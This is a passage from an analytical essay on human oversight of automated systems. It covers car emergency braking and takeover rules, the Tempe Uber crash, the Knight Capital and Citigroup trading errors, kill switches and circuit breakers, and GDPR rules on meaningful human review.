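| 100 km/h | 139 m | 3.0 s | 1.5 s |

Between the values in the last two columns, the software can still stop the car in time, but a driver who has not yet reacted cannot. Real margins are smaller, because brakes take a few tenths of a second to build up force and many roads are wet.

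A driver can also swerve hard, which moves the car sideways by about its own width in roughly three-quarters of a second, whatever the speed. At 80 km/h, software that brakes only once the driver can no longer steer round the obstacle will brake too late to stop before hitting it. To stop in time, it has to brake while the driver can still swerve, so it will sometimes brake when the driver would have steered clear.

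Braking when there is no hazard is also dangerous, since the car behind may not stop. In one test in the US standard, the car drives over a steel plate like those used to cover roadworks, and the system must not brake appreciably. Land Line's *NHTSA*, an article for truck drivers, mentions complaints about heavy vehicles that braked for the shadow of an overpass. As with an airbag's threshold, making the system quicker to act also makes it act by mistake more often.

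### Overriding the brakes and switching them off

*UN Regulation No. 152*, which many countries outside the United States apply to cars and vans, requires that drivers be able to interrupt both the warning and the emergency braking. Any positive action that suggests the driver is aware of the emergency must be enough, such as pressing the accelerator to the floor or using the indicator. Manufacturers may also fit an off switch if using it takes at least two deliberate actions and the system comes back on the next time someone starts the car. Some cars turn off emergency braking when the driver switches off stability control. A 2026 proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152* would require two deliberate actions in that case too.

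The US standard, FMVSS 127, is stricter about switches. Except in police vehicles, makers may not provide a control that lowers the system's performance below the required level. The system may also turn off in a few modes, such as towing or low-range four-wheel drive. But the standard's requirements do not guarantee the driver a way to interrupt the braking. In the tests, the driver lifts off the accelerator within half a second of the warning, so the tests do not cover a driver who keeps pressing it.

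A driver who overrides automatic braking is responding to something on the road at that moment, perhaps a gap that the software has not allowed for, whereas a driver who turns the system off in the morning gives up its help in every emergency that day, including unforeseeable ones. There is a good case for protecting the override and restricting the off switch. The UN rule protects the override more clearly, and the US rule restricts the switch more clearly. But overrides are also risky, because a driver who panics and hits the wrong pedal also appears to have taken positive action.

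The two rules also differ in the speeds at which a car must avoid a collision. Under the UN regulation, a car must avoid hitting a stationary car only at speeds up to about 40 km/h. Above that, it may hit the other car at a reduced speed. FMVSS 127 requires the car to stop without contact from up to 80 km/h by itself, and from up to 100 km/h if the driver also brakes a second after the warning. At those speeds, the car has to brake early, when the driver may still intend to swerve, so the lack of an override clause matters more.

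Carmakers have fought the US rule on these grounds among others. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) recounts that the industry's trade association petitioned against it within weeks and sued in January 2025. The court put the case on hold the following month. On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed to move the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031, but the 2029 date stands unless the agency adopts the change. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that preliminary tests of 2025 models had found that current systems struggle at high speed and in poor light, and that safety advocates consider the delay unnecessary.

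Most new cars in the United States already have automatic emergency braking. Under a voluntary agreement, 20 carmakers had fitted it to at least 95 percent of their vehicles by the end of 2023, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*. The dispute is about how well it must work. NHTSA estimated that the full standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent 24,000 injuries a year, while the trade association says it would make cars brake unpredictably.

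### Handing the car back to the driver

Unlike emergency braking, which assists someone who is driving, automated lane keeping lets that person stop driving for a while. On motorway-type roads, the system steers, accelerates and brakes, and the driver may attend to something else but must be ready to take over. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* sets the conditions for these systems. It originally limited them to 60 km/h, and the amendments described in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) raised the limit to 130 km/h.

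When the system is about to reach its limits, for example because the motorway is ending, it issues a *transition demand*, a signal telling the driver to take over. Any built-in screen the driver was using for something else must shut off at once. The car keeps driving while the warning grows more insistent. If the driver has not responded after at least ten seconds, the car starts a *minimum-risk manoeuvre*. It puts on its hazard lights and slows down, normally in its own lane, until it stops or the driver takes over. If there is a severe fault, the car may start this manoeuvre immediately.

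The demand that the driver take over is meant for situations that leave some time to respond. If a crash is imminent, the system has to brake or take other evasive action itself. For an event it can anticipate, such as a motorway exit, it has to warn the driver early enough that the car can still stop beforehand if nobody responds. The regulation gives the driver a chance to take over without depending on it, although stopping in a motorway lane is still dangerous.

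At 130 km/h a car travels 361 m in ten seconds. Whether ten seconds is long enough for a driver to take over from the automation depends on what the driver has to do. In a 2019 article on liability and control, the policy researcher Ben Wagner cites figures of about 10 seconds to regain basic control of a car and 30 to 40 seconds to regain adequate control. Natasha Merat and colleagues found similar times in a 2014 driving simulator experiment. They switched the automation off either at regular intervals, which drivers could predict, or after the driver had been looking away from the road. Drivers who could predict the change steered more steadily after about 10 seconds, but drivers in both conditions took about 35 to 40 seconds to settle into a stable position in the lane.

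Other studies give much shorter times. Bo Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 takeover studies in 2019 and found an average takeover time of just under three seconds. Drivers responded faster when the situation was urgent and more slowly when they were holding a phone or tablet. In a 2017 simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, 26 people had no urgent reason to take control on a motorway and did so at their own pace, sometimes after reading. The fastest needed about 2 seconds and the slowest nearly 26.

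These results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers timed different things. The short times usually end when the driver first brakes, steers or takes the wheel, whereas Merat and colleagues timed how long drivers took to drive steadily again. A driver can grab the wheel in three seconds and still drive badly for the next half-minute, during which the law may treat her as fully in control. The ten-second rule protects slow responders, like some of those in Eriksson and Stanton's study, but does little for someone who takes over promptly without understanding the traffic around her. All three results come largely or wholly from simulators, where nobody can get hurt and the volunteers expect something to happen.

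Supervising a car continuously is harder than waiting for a demand to take over. Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio (2023), in *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*, argue that people cannot realistically sustain the attention this role requires, because having too little mental work makes distraction almost unavoidable. They conclude that someone without a fair opportunity to meet an obligation deserves less blame for failing.

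Suryana (2026), in *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, studied people who use partially automated cars and ran a simulator experiment. Data on how people drove could partly show whether the car met the tracking condition, which requires it to respond to human reasons. The data could not establish tracing, which depends on what people understand and feel responsible for. Suryana also argues that operators will keep feeling responsible only if they continuously see the situation as potentially hazardous. If he is right, people will supervise a system poorly when it makes them feel relaxed.

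### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with its own experimental driving system, and an employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. The fullest account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

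| Seconds before impact | Events in the car |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Laser sensor detects her as an unknown object |
| 4.2 | Software classifies her as a vehicle again |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Classification alternates between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | Software classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.2 | Software recognises that a collision is imminent and holds back the brakes for one second |
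| 0.2 | An alert sounds and the car begins to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer left |

The sensors had detected her in plenty of time. But each time the software reclassified her, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was moving across the road. It predicted that an unknown object would stay still and that a vehicle or bicycle would continue along its lane. It could predict that a pedestrian was crossing away from a crosswalk only if it kept classifying her as a pedestrian, which it never did.

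Uber's engineers chose the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. When the software detected an emergency, it suppressed braking for a second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when that second began. Afterwards, it would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

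Uber had also limited braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³. At that rate, braking takes 1.4 seconds to reach the limit, but only 1.2 seconds remained before impact when the software detected the danger. Even without the one-second delay, the system could not have reached the braking limit in time.

The Volvo came from the factory with its own collision warning and emergency braking, which Uber had disabled for automated driving. Uber said the two systems were incompatible at the time, Streetsblog USA reports. In simulations Volvo later ran for the investigators, its factory system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movements and greatly reduced the speed of impact in the other three.

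Uber relied on the operator instead. Its procedures required her to watch the road, keep her hands above the wheel and her foot above the brake, and take over in an emergency. The company expected her to intervene only if a collision was imminent, not just because the software had misclassified something. She therefore had to judge whether the car was about to correct itself, and it gave her no signal when it suppressed its own braking. Bloomberg reported that Uber had cut its crews from two people to one about five months earlier.

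The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes. In-car video shows the operator looking down for an extended period towards where she had put her phone. She looked up about a second before the impact. At the car's speed of about 45 mph (20 m/s), a driver with the 1.5-second reaction time used above would have had to see the danger about 2.6 seconds before impact to stop in time. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

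The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It found that Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its operators and lack of measures against complacency contributed, as did Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient supervision of testing. The board does not determine legal liability. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which had already settled with members of Herzberg's family. A grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years' supervised probation.

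### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" to describe how blame for an automated system's failure falls on the nearest person, even if that person had limited control over the system. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the person absorbs the moral and legal blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Elish's 2019 article examines the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of Air France Flight 447. In both cases, public accounts focused on the operators' errors, although the design of the machinery had shaped what the operators could see and do.

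Tempe closely fits part of this description. Only the operator faced criminal punishment, but other people at Uber made her attention so important when they disabled the Volvo's automatic emergency braking, programmed the one-second delay and left one person alone in the car. The NTSB called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the habit of no longer watching a system that usually works. Uber should have expected it, and managers could have used the camera pointing at the operator to check how well she was watching.

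The claim that she lacked control is weaker. She had a working brake pedal and, according to the NTSB's analysis, probably enough time to use it. The board ruled out fatigue, impairment and unfamiliarity with the system as factors. Looking at a phone while supervising an experimental car at 45 mph goes beyond letting one's mind wander. The operator in Tempe mainly needed to watch the road, whereas the pilots in Elish's aircraft example had to interpret confusing instruments in a crisis.

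The operator probably deserved some of the blame, but she should not have been the only person a court punished. She had real control, but only for a few seconds of one journey, while Uber's decisions affected every journey its test cars made. After the crash, Uber made changes that no operator could have made from the driver's seat. It made Volvo's emergency braking available during automated driving and changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changed. Fortune (2019) reports Uber's claim that the new software would have started braking for Herzberg more than four seconds before the impact.

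### Moving the duties from driver to company

Lawmakers can reduce the crumple-zone problem by deciding beforehand who is responsible for the driving. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does this for vehicles that the government authorises as self-driving. To qualify, a vehicle must meet safety principles intended to make it at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver. An *authorised self-driving entity*, usually the maker or software developer, is responsible for ensuring that the vehicle continues to qualify.

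A person who could take the wheel is called the *user-in-charge*. While the car drives itself, the user-in-charge is immune from prosecution for how it drives, but remains responsible for matters such as insurance and must respond to a transition demand. If a vehicle travels without a user-in-charge, a licensed operator must oversee the journey and deal with problems such as breakdowns. Regulators can fine a company or withdraw its authorisation, and a company that conceals safety information or gives false information may be committing a crime.

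The Act would not have protected the operator in Tempe from prosecution. It gives immunity only in vehicles that have passed the authorisation process, and a safety driver in a prototype is still legally the driver. The Act is also not fully in operation. The government said in 2025 that it would bring forward pilots of driverless passenger services to spring 2026 and implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* describes an older British system for listing self-driving vehicles. When a listed vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer compensates the victim first and can then claim against whoever was at fault.

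A draft UN regulation would apply similar thinking to automated driving more generally, whereas Regulation 157 covers one function on one kind of road. The UN's working party on automated vehicles prepared the draft for a vote in June 2026. It deals with type approval, the process by which many countries clear a vehicle design for sale. Under the draft, the manufacturer has to present a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough for its intended use. Authorities also audit how the company manages safety. Much of this is control in advance, but the company must also monitor its vehicles on the road and report problems.

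American regulators are moving to allow vehicles without a driver's controls before they have a comparable federal approval system. In June 2026 NHTSA proposed to stop requiring brake pedals in vehicles driven only by software. Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that a passenger might interfere with the driving by pressing the pedal, accidentally or deliberately. NHTSA withdrew its proposal for a voluntary programme to evaluate automated vehicles on the same day. A passenger without a pedal is in roughly the same position as a passenger in front of an airbag, except that the software makes decisions throughout the journey.

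### What remote assistants can decide

People still support driverless taxis remotely. *Remote driving* means that someone elsewhere steers and brakes the vehicle in real time. With *remote assistance*, a person only answers a question or suggests a course of action, and the vehicle does the driving. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, says that its cars contact a remote assistant in ambiguous situations, such as when traffic cones make it unclear which lane is closed. The assistant can pick an option or propose a path, but the car's software decides whether and how to follow that advice.

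Remote assistance works when the car can wait. An assistant needs time to receive the request, study the camera images and work out what is happening, and the connection may be slow or fail. The assistant can help a stationary taxi get past roadworks but cannot be expected to brake for a child who runs into the road. The American brake proposal reflects this limit by requiring onboard equipment to control the brakes, so a vehicle could not rely solely on remote commands.

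ThePeriod just after a crash can also pass too quickly for a person to intervene. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and steered towards the kerb to get out of traffic, dragging her about 20 feet (6 m). A person who knew she was under the car would have kept it still. Cruise had set the response in advance, and the car carried it out before anyone could stop it remotely.

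Remote assistants can make mistakes even when the car waits for them. In January 2024 a Waymo car in San Francisco entered a junction on a red light after a remote assistant gave it the wrong instruction, and a moped rider braked and fell. The assistant had real influence over that decision and may deserve some blame. But the company chose how much of the junction the assistant could see, how many cars each assistant helped and whether the software would accept an instruction to pass a red light.

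## Automated trading: limits, alarms and kill switches

Much share trading is too fast for a person to approve each trade. When news changes what a share is worth, trading firms race to buy or sell at the old price before whoever offered that price can withdraw it. Matteo Aquilina, Eric Budish and Peter O'Neill studied these races on the London Stock Exchange and found that they most commonly lasted 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). A person who needs 200 milliseconds to press a button takes at least 20,000 times as long.

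### From algorithm to exchange

A trading algorithm decides such things as whether to buy, when, how much and at what price. Suppose a pension fund asks its broker to buy 100,000 shares, an instruction traders call the *parent order*. An algorithm divides it into many small *child orders*, because one huge order would push the price up. The broker's computers check the price and size of each child order, and a router chooses an exchange and sends the order there. The exchange's computer matches it with someone else's offer to sell or holds it in a queue. An order reaches the exchange in microseconds if the broker's machines are in the same building, and in about four milliseconds if it travels by microwave radio from Chicago to the data centres near New York.

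Child orders go out far too quickly for a person to review each one. People instead approve the algorithm after testing it, set limits on what it may send, watch for alerts while it runs, and stop it if something goes wrong. An airbag fires once, but a faulty algorithm may go on sending orders for minutes or hours, so a person may have time to stop it.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, an American broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million in one morning after a mistake in installing software. The fullest account is the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. Knight neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings.

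Knight had written new code for its order router, which ran on eight servers. The code reused a yes-or-no setting that had once switched on Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on the servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that signaled to Power Peg when a parent order was complete, without retesting the function. In late July 2012, a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers. Nobody noticed, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check.

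When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers worked properly. On the eighth, the setting switched on Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because it no longer had its counter. From 212 customer orders, Knight's router produced over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, nearly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want in 80 companies. It was short by about $3.15 billion in another 74, having sold shares it did not have and would need to buy.

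Staff had a chance to prevent this. From about 8:01, an internal system sent a group of employees 97 emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". But Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and employees generally did not read them when they arrived.

After the opening, senior staff saw an unusually large position building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. The screen they were watching did not display the limit, raised no alarm and could not stop orders. It also fell behind when trading was heavy. The account collected positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly trace them. The technology team looked for the fault while the router stayed connected to the market. At one point the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which set off Power Peg on those as well.

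The loss averaged about $10.2 million a minute ($460 million over 45 minutes). If it had built up evenly, a stop after five minutes would have limited it to about $51 million and saved about $409 million. The saving could have been larger, because much of the loss depended on the prices Knight got when it disposed of the shares, and a smaller position is usually cheaper to unload. But it would have been smaller if the router did more of its trading in the first minutes.

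Knight's employees had plenty of time in 45 minutes to disconnect the system. They were at their desks and could see that something was wrong, but they had no procedure for such an incident, so they tried to find the cause before stopping the orders. The SEC concluded that the technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Knight was losing $10 million a minute, so it would have been better to disconnect the router first and find the fault afterwards, though in a lending office it often makes sense to understand a problem before acting.

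Knight had also missed an earlier warning. In October 2011, one of its desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. The company fixed the system involved but did not check more broadly whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

Intervention after the trades did little to help Knight. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only the six stocks whose prices had moved furthest. Outside investors rescued the company with about $400 million, and it merged with a competitor in 2013. Knight also paid $12 million to settle what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

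### Citigroup in London, 2 May 2022

A trader at Citigroup's London business wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of a client's trade. The *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority describes how the trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the box for their value. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the system built a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion.

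The trader checked the figure, but in a field that depended on an outside data feed. The feed was unavailable, so the software used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000. This looked right to the trader, who meant to sell $58 million worth. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:48 | The desk that normally monitors such orders hands over to another desk because of staff leave |
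| 08:54 | The trader enters the basket |
| 08:56 | A pop-up lists 711 warnings, 18 of them visible without scrolling. The trader overrides those that allow it, then confirms the remaining orders |
| 08:56:40 to 08:56:46 | The trading system generates 284 alerts about unusually large orders |
| 09:07 | The trader notices an unexpected position |
| 09:10:30 | The trader cancels the orders |
| 09:31 | A separate monitoring team emails the desk covering for the absent staff |

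Limits that the trader could not override blocked $248 billion of the basket, and later checks removed another $7 billion. The remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm designed to spread the selling over the rest of the day. While the algorithm ran, further controls suspended most of its orders. By the time the trader cancelled the order, the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares, 24 times the intended amount, and Citigroup lost $48 million. A broad index of European shares fell just over 4 percent within five minutes of the first sales.

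The staff who should have caught the error were meanwhile phoning trading desks and reading the news to find out why the market was falling. They did not at first connect the fall with an order from their own firm. The trader had time to correct the mistake largely because the algorithm was designed to sell gradually, to get a good price.

### Warnings people can dismiss and limits they cannot

At trading firms, a *soft block* is a warning that the trader can dismiss, and a *hard block* is a limit that the trader cannot override. Citigroup's system put both kinds in the same pop-up. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, which oversees the soundness of British banks, reports that 65 of the 711 alerts concerned hard blocks. The trader could dismiss the other 646 together without scrolling through them.

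On paper, the trader had full control at that moment, since the pop-up also offered a "Cancel all" button. A second window then showed the value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended sale, and the trader clicked "OK". Unlike Article 36's token operator, the trader could see the decisive number, but only after a long list of warnings and a check that had seemed to confirm the order. Better-designed warnings would probably have helped, though relying on them alone would be rash.

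A hard block on the basket's total value would have cancelled all of its orders. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the incident, but London had a hard block only on each order within a basket, set at $2 billion. Another control suspended trading in a share if its price moved too far. Staff had loosened that limit from 5 to 15 percent at the start of the COVID pandemic and had not reviewed it in the two years since.

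A hard block must be set above the largest trade the firm might want to make, so it can let through errors below that size. Citigroup gave its London desk the $4 billion limit within two weeks, but that is still 69 times what the trader meant to sell. If the trader had added one extra zero, the basket would have come to $580 million and passed under the limit. A soft block at $100 million would then have been more useful, provided someone read the warning. Citigroup also lowered the hard block on individual orders to $250 million.

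A hard block lets people exercise control in advance, by choosing a limit when no client is waiting. EU law allows a firm to submit a blocked order in exceptional cases, but the risk management staff must verify it and a designated person must authorise it. This gives a second person time to ask whether the trader intended an order such as a $444 billion share sale.

The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), counts a block as hard only if neither the trader nor the trading desk can override it. Traders must also be unable to get round it by splitting a large order, and any change to the limit should involve risk and compliance staff. For soft blocks, the briefing recommends requiring an active step from the trader, such as retyping the order's details. If the London trader had needed to retype the basket's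 value, the mistake would have been much harder to miss.

### What the law requires

The US market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, dates from November 2010 and applies to brokers with direct access to exchanges. They must have automatic controls that prevent orders above set credit or capital limits, and controls against duplicate orders and orders with an implausible price or size. They must review these controls at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule. Knight's chief executive had signed a statement that the firm had "processes" for complying, but the SEC did not accept this as certification that the controls complied. The rule lets firms choose their limits and does not specify how fast they must react.

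EU law is more detailed. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), a firm must set out how it develops and tests an algorithm before using it, and a person whom senior management designates must authorise its use. The regulation's chapter *Resilience of Trading Systems*, which Britain kept after leaving the EU, covers what happens once the algorithm is running:

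- Automatic checks must block orders with an abnormal price, value or volume, and limit the number of messages the firm sends.
- After a set number of repeated executions, the system must switch itself off until a designated employee turns it back on.
- Both the trader in charge and an independent risk function must monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of the event.
- The firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, which the regulation calls "kill functionality".

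At its average rate, Knight made about 7,400 trades every five seconds, which eventually lost about $850,000. Both figures are small fractions of the totals, so the speed of the alert matters less than whether anyone responds. Citigroup's 284 alerts appeared within about six seconds of the orders reaching the algorithm, but the desk on duty did not escalate them. The trader cancelled the orders almost 14 minutes later without any help from the alerts.

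The kill function only cancels orders that are still waiting and does not undo completed trades. Cancelling worked for Citigroup because most of the basket was still unsold. At Knight, cancelling orders would have achieved little by itself because the router would have sent new ones straight away. Knight needed to disconnect the router, and the European rules therefore also require arrangements for shutting down an algorithm or a whole trading system.

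Some firms require a trader to authorise orders before they are sent, but this does not take them outside these rules. ESMA treats trading as algorithmic if a computer has chosen the price, quantity or timing, even if a person approves the order. Data protection law gives human involvement more weight, but ESMA's stricter approach seems right for trading, since the London trader's approval of every order in the basket made none of them safer.

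### What supervisors found in 2025 and 2026

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money. All ten had adequate pre-trade controls, and they generally introduced new algorithms slowly, some with small pilot trades. The weaknesses were more in the organisation around the controls. Some firms tested their algorithms against too few market conditions. Some had not clearly defined who was responsible for a control, or their list of algorithms did not show who could operate them. Some compliance staff did not understand well how the controls worked. The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to an information request, disclosed that the regulator had required two of the firms to attest to their progress.

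These are failures of tracing. Citigroup's neglected 15 percent threshold was similar, and the gap became apparent only after something else had gone wrong.

For its briefing, ESMA drew on a 2024 review it carried out with national supervisors after a sudden fall in Nordic markets in 2022. Most firms had pre-trade controls, but practices differed and were "not always robust". In the briefing, which is not binding, ESMA expects firms to apply limits to parent orders as well as child orders. It also expects them to check that the child orders do not add up to more than the parent, which would address the exact fault at Knight.

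The briefing also discusses trading signals from machine learning and generative AI, which ordinary algorithms then turn into orders, often without human intervention. Firms should account for the full range of possible signals when they set their limits. They should also watch for small recalibrations that add up to a material change nobody has tested. After enough of these, the people who approved the algorithm may no longer know what it will do, which is a practical reason to exclude systems that keep learning, as Wood does. A hard limit on orders still holds, because it does not depend on how the algorithm reached its decision.

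### Pausing the whole market

Exchanges can give everybody more time to decide by pausing trading. The best-known example comes from the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices fell and largely recovered within about half an hour. According to a joint account published that September by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures, an investment firm began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index that afternoon, worth about $4.1 billion. Its algorithm aimed to sell 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-speed traders bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume, so the algorithm sold faster. It finished in about 20 minutes. The firm had earlier used human traders and several algorithms to make a sale of the same size, which took more than five hours.

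At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and then began to recover. Some dispute the regulators' account of what caused the crash, and US prosecutors later secured the conviction of a London trader, Navinder Sarao, over manipulation of the same market. But the timing suggests that the pause helped. Five seconds gave new buyers' orders time to arrive, though a person could hardly have worked out what was happening that quickly.

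Individual shares had no comparable pause that day. Some traded at a cent and others at $100,000, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. US exchanges now pause trading in a share for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of a permitted band for 15 seconds. That gives people time to telephone each other, check the news and withdraw a mistaken order.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires exchanges to have mechanisms to manage volatility. According to the text on Better Regulation, a legal information service, exchanges must also limit the number of orders each member sends per second and be able to suspend a member's access or cancel its orders. An exchange can therefore sometimes stop a firm's trading when the firm fails to do so. Firms still need their own controls, because a pause triggered by price movements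 won't stop a faulty algorithm trading a share whose price hardly moves, and the exchange may not know which orders a firm intended.

### When stopping does harm

Traders have good reason to be wary of kill switches. Suppose an algorithm buys shares and sells matching futures to limit the firm's losses if the market falls. If someone stops it after the purchase but before the sale, the firm holds the shares without that protection. Stopping an algorithm can also hurt other people. The FCA describes algorithmic trading firms as a major source of liquidity, the supply of willing buyers and sellers that lets others trade quickly without moving the price much. If many of these firms withdraw at once, an ordinary seller may find no buyer near the last price.

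In their joint report on the flash crash, the two US regulators found that many firms' automated systems paused when prices moved suddenly, as their designers had intended. Some firms then traded less or withdrew from the market, which is partly why buyers for some shares disappeared. Stopping was sensible for each firm individually, but together these decisions made the fall worse.

The European rules partly address this problem. A firm must be able to shut down an algorithm "without creating disorderly trading conditions", and it may respond to an alert with an orderly withdrawal instead of a sudden halt. It must also be able to identify which algorithm and which trader or client is responsible for each order, so it can stop one and leave the rest running. A pause by the exchange also avoids part of the problem, because everyone stops and restarts together.

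Stopping is easiest to justify when an algorithm is sending orders nobody intended. If Knight had disconnected after five minutes, and its positions had grown evenly, it would have held about $390 million of unwanted shares and a short position of about $350 million. Those positions would have been a serious problem, but they grew nine times larger because Knight kept trading. The objection to stopping has more force when a sound algorithm is trading in a turbulent market, where withdrawing may cost the firm money and leave its customers with nobody to trade with.

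Staff may be unable to tell these situations apart in the first few minutes, so it is safer to decide beforehand what should trigger a stop. A loss alone is a poor trigger, because sound algorithms also lose money on bad days. Selling more shares than customers ordered is a much clearer sign of a fault. Part of Knight's order system recorded that the 212 customer orders were complete, but Knight had not built a way to pass that information to the router.

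## How the law defines meaningful human involvement

Unlike Europe's rules on algorithmic trading, the rules for automated decisions in European data protection law stop applying once a person takes a real part in the decision. A bank may therefore be tempted to involve an employee in lending decisions just to avoid those rules. Courts and regulators have had to work out how much that employee must do for the rules to stop applying.

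### What Article 22 covers

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, took effect in May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law permits it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

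A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's rights or legal status, as when an authority refuses a benefit or sets a tax bill. The phrase "similarly significant" extends the rule to decisions that matter about as much in practice. British law uses the same words. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives examples. Automatically refusing an online credit application qualifies, while recommending a film usually does not. Freezing a bank account over suspected fraud can qualify because it affects the customer's finances. If a decision would affect some people much more seriously than others, and the organisation can't reliably tell them apart, the ICO advises protecting everyone.

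Airbags can affect people significantly, but they fall outside Article 22 because it concerns decisions based on personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. A basic airbag control unit holds no information about who is in the car. The ICO also takes the view that software makes a decision only if it evaluates personal information. When a business decides in advance which payment cards to accept, its card reader only applies that decision. Similarly, an airbag applies a threshold that engineers have already set. A sensor that weighs the occupant complicates the comparison slightly, but it still doesn't identify anyone or assess their record.

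The ICO's distinction is harder to apply to lending. A bank that rejects everyone below a certain income is also applying a rule that a person set beforehand. If that exempted the decision from the law, lenders could avoid the law by writing down their criteria. The better reading is probably that an income limit is a crude way of evaluating the applicant, whereas the card reader checks only the card.

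The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to reword Article 22. Among other things, the new wording would make clear that a company can rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision instead. The proposal can become law only if the European Parliament and the member states agree. A separate EU law that took effect in July 2026 amended the AI Act but did not change Article 22.

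### More than a token gesture

Article 22 doesn't define "solely". Europe's data protection regulators, then meeting as the Article 29 Working Party, interpreted it in guidelines (WP251) finalised in February 2018. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document from the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, quotes the main points. An organisation cannot avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement", and any oversight of the decision must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

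In the regulators' 2017 draft, the last requirement was that reviewers consider "all the available input and output data", which suggests checking what went into the software against what came out. The final text refers instead to "relevant" data, which can include facts the software never had. The Dutch authority gives the example of an algorithm that flags a warehouse worker for clocking in late, when a manager would know that the worker had a dentist's appointment that day. A reviewer who saw only the algorithm's data could confirm that the worker was late and miss the reason.

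On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on claims of human review in cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Some of the drivers had lost their Uber accounts after the company's systems detected signs of fraud. Uber said that specialists on its risk team had investigated before closing the accounts, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021. The appeal court found that Uber had not shown that the staff's role was much more than symbolic, partly because the company had not explained the staff's qualifications and knowledge.

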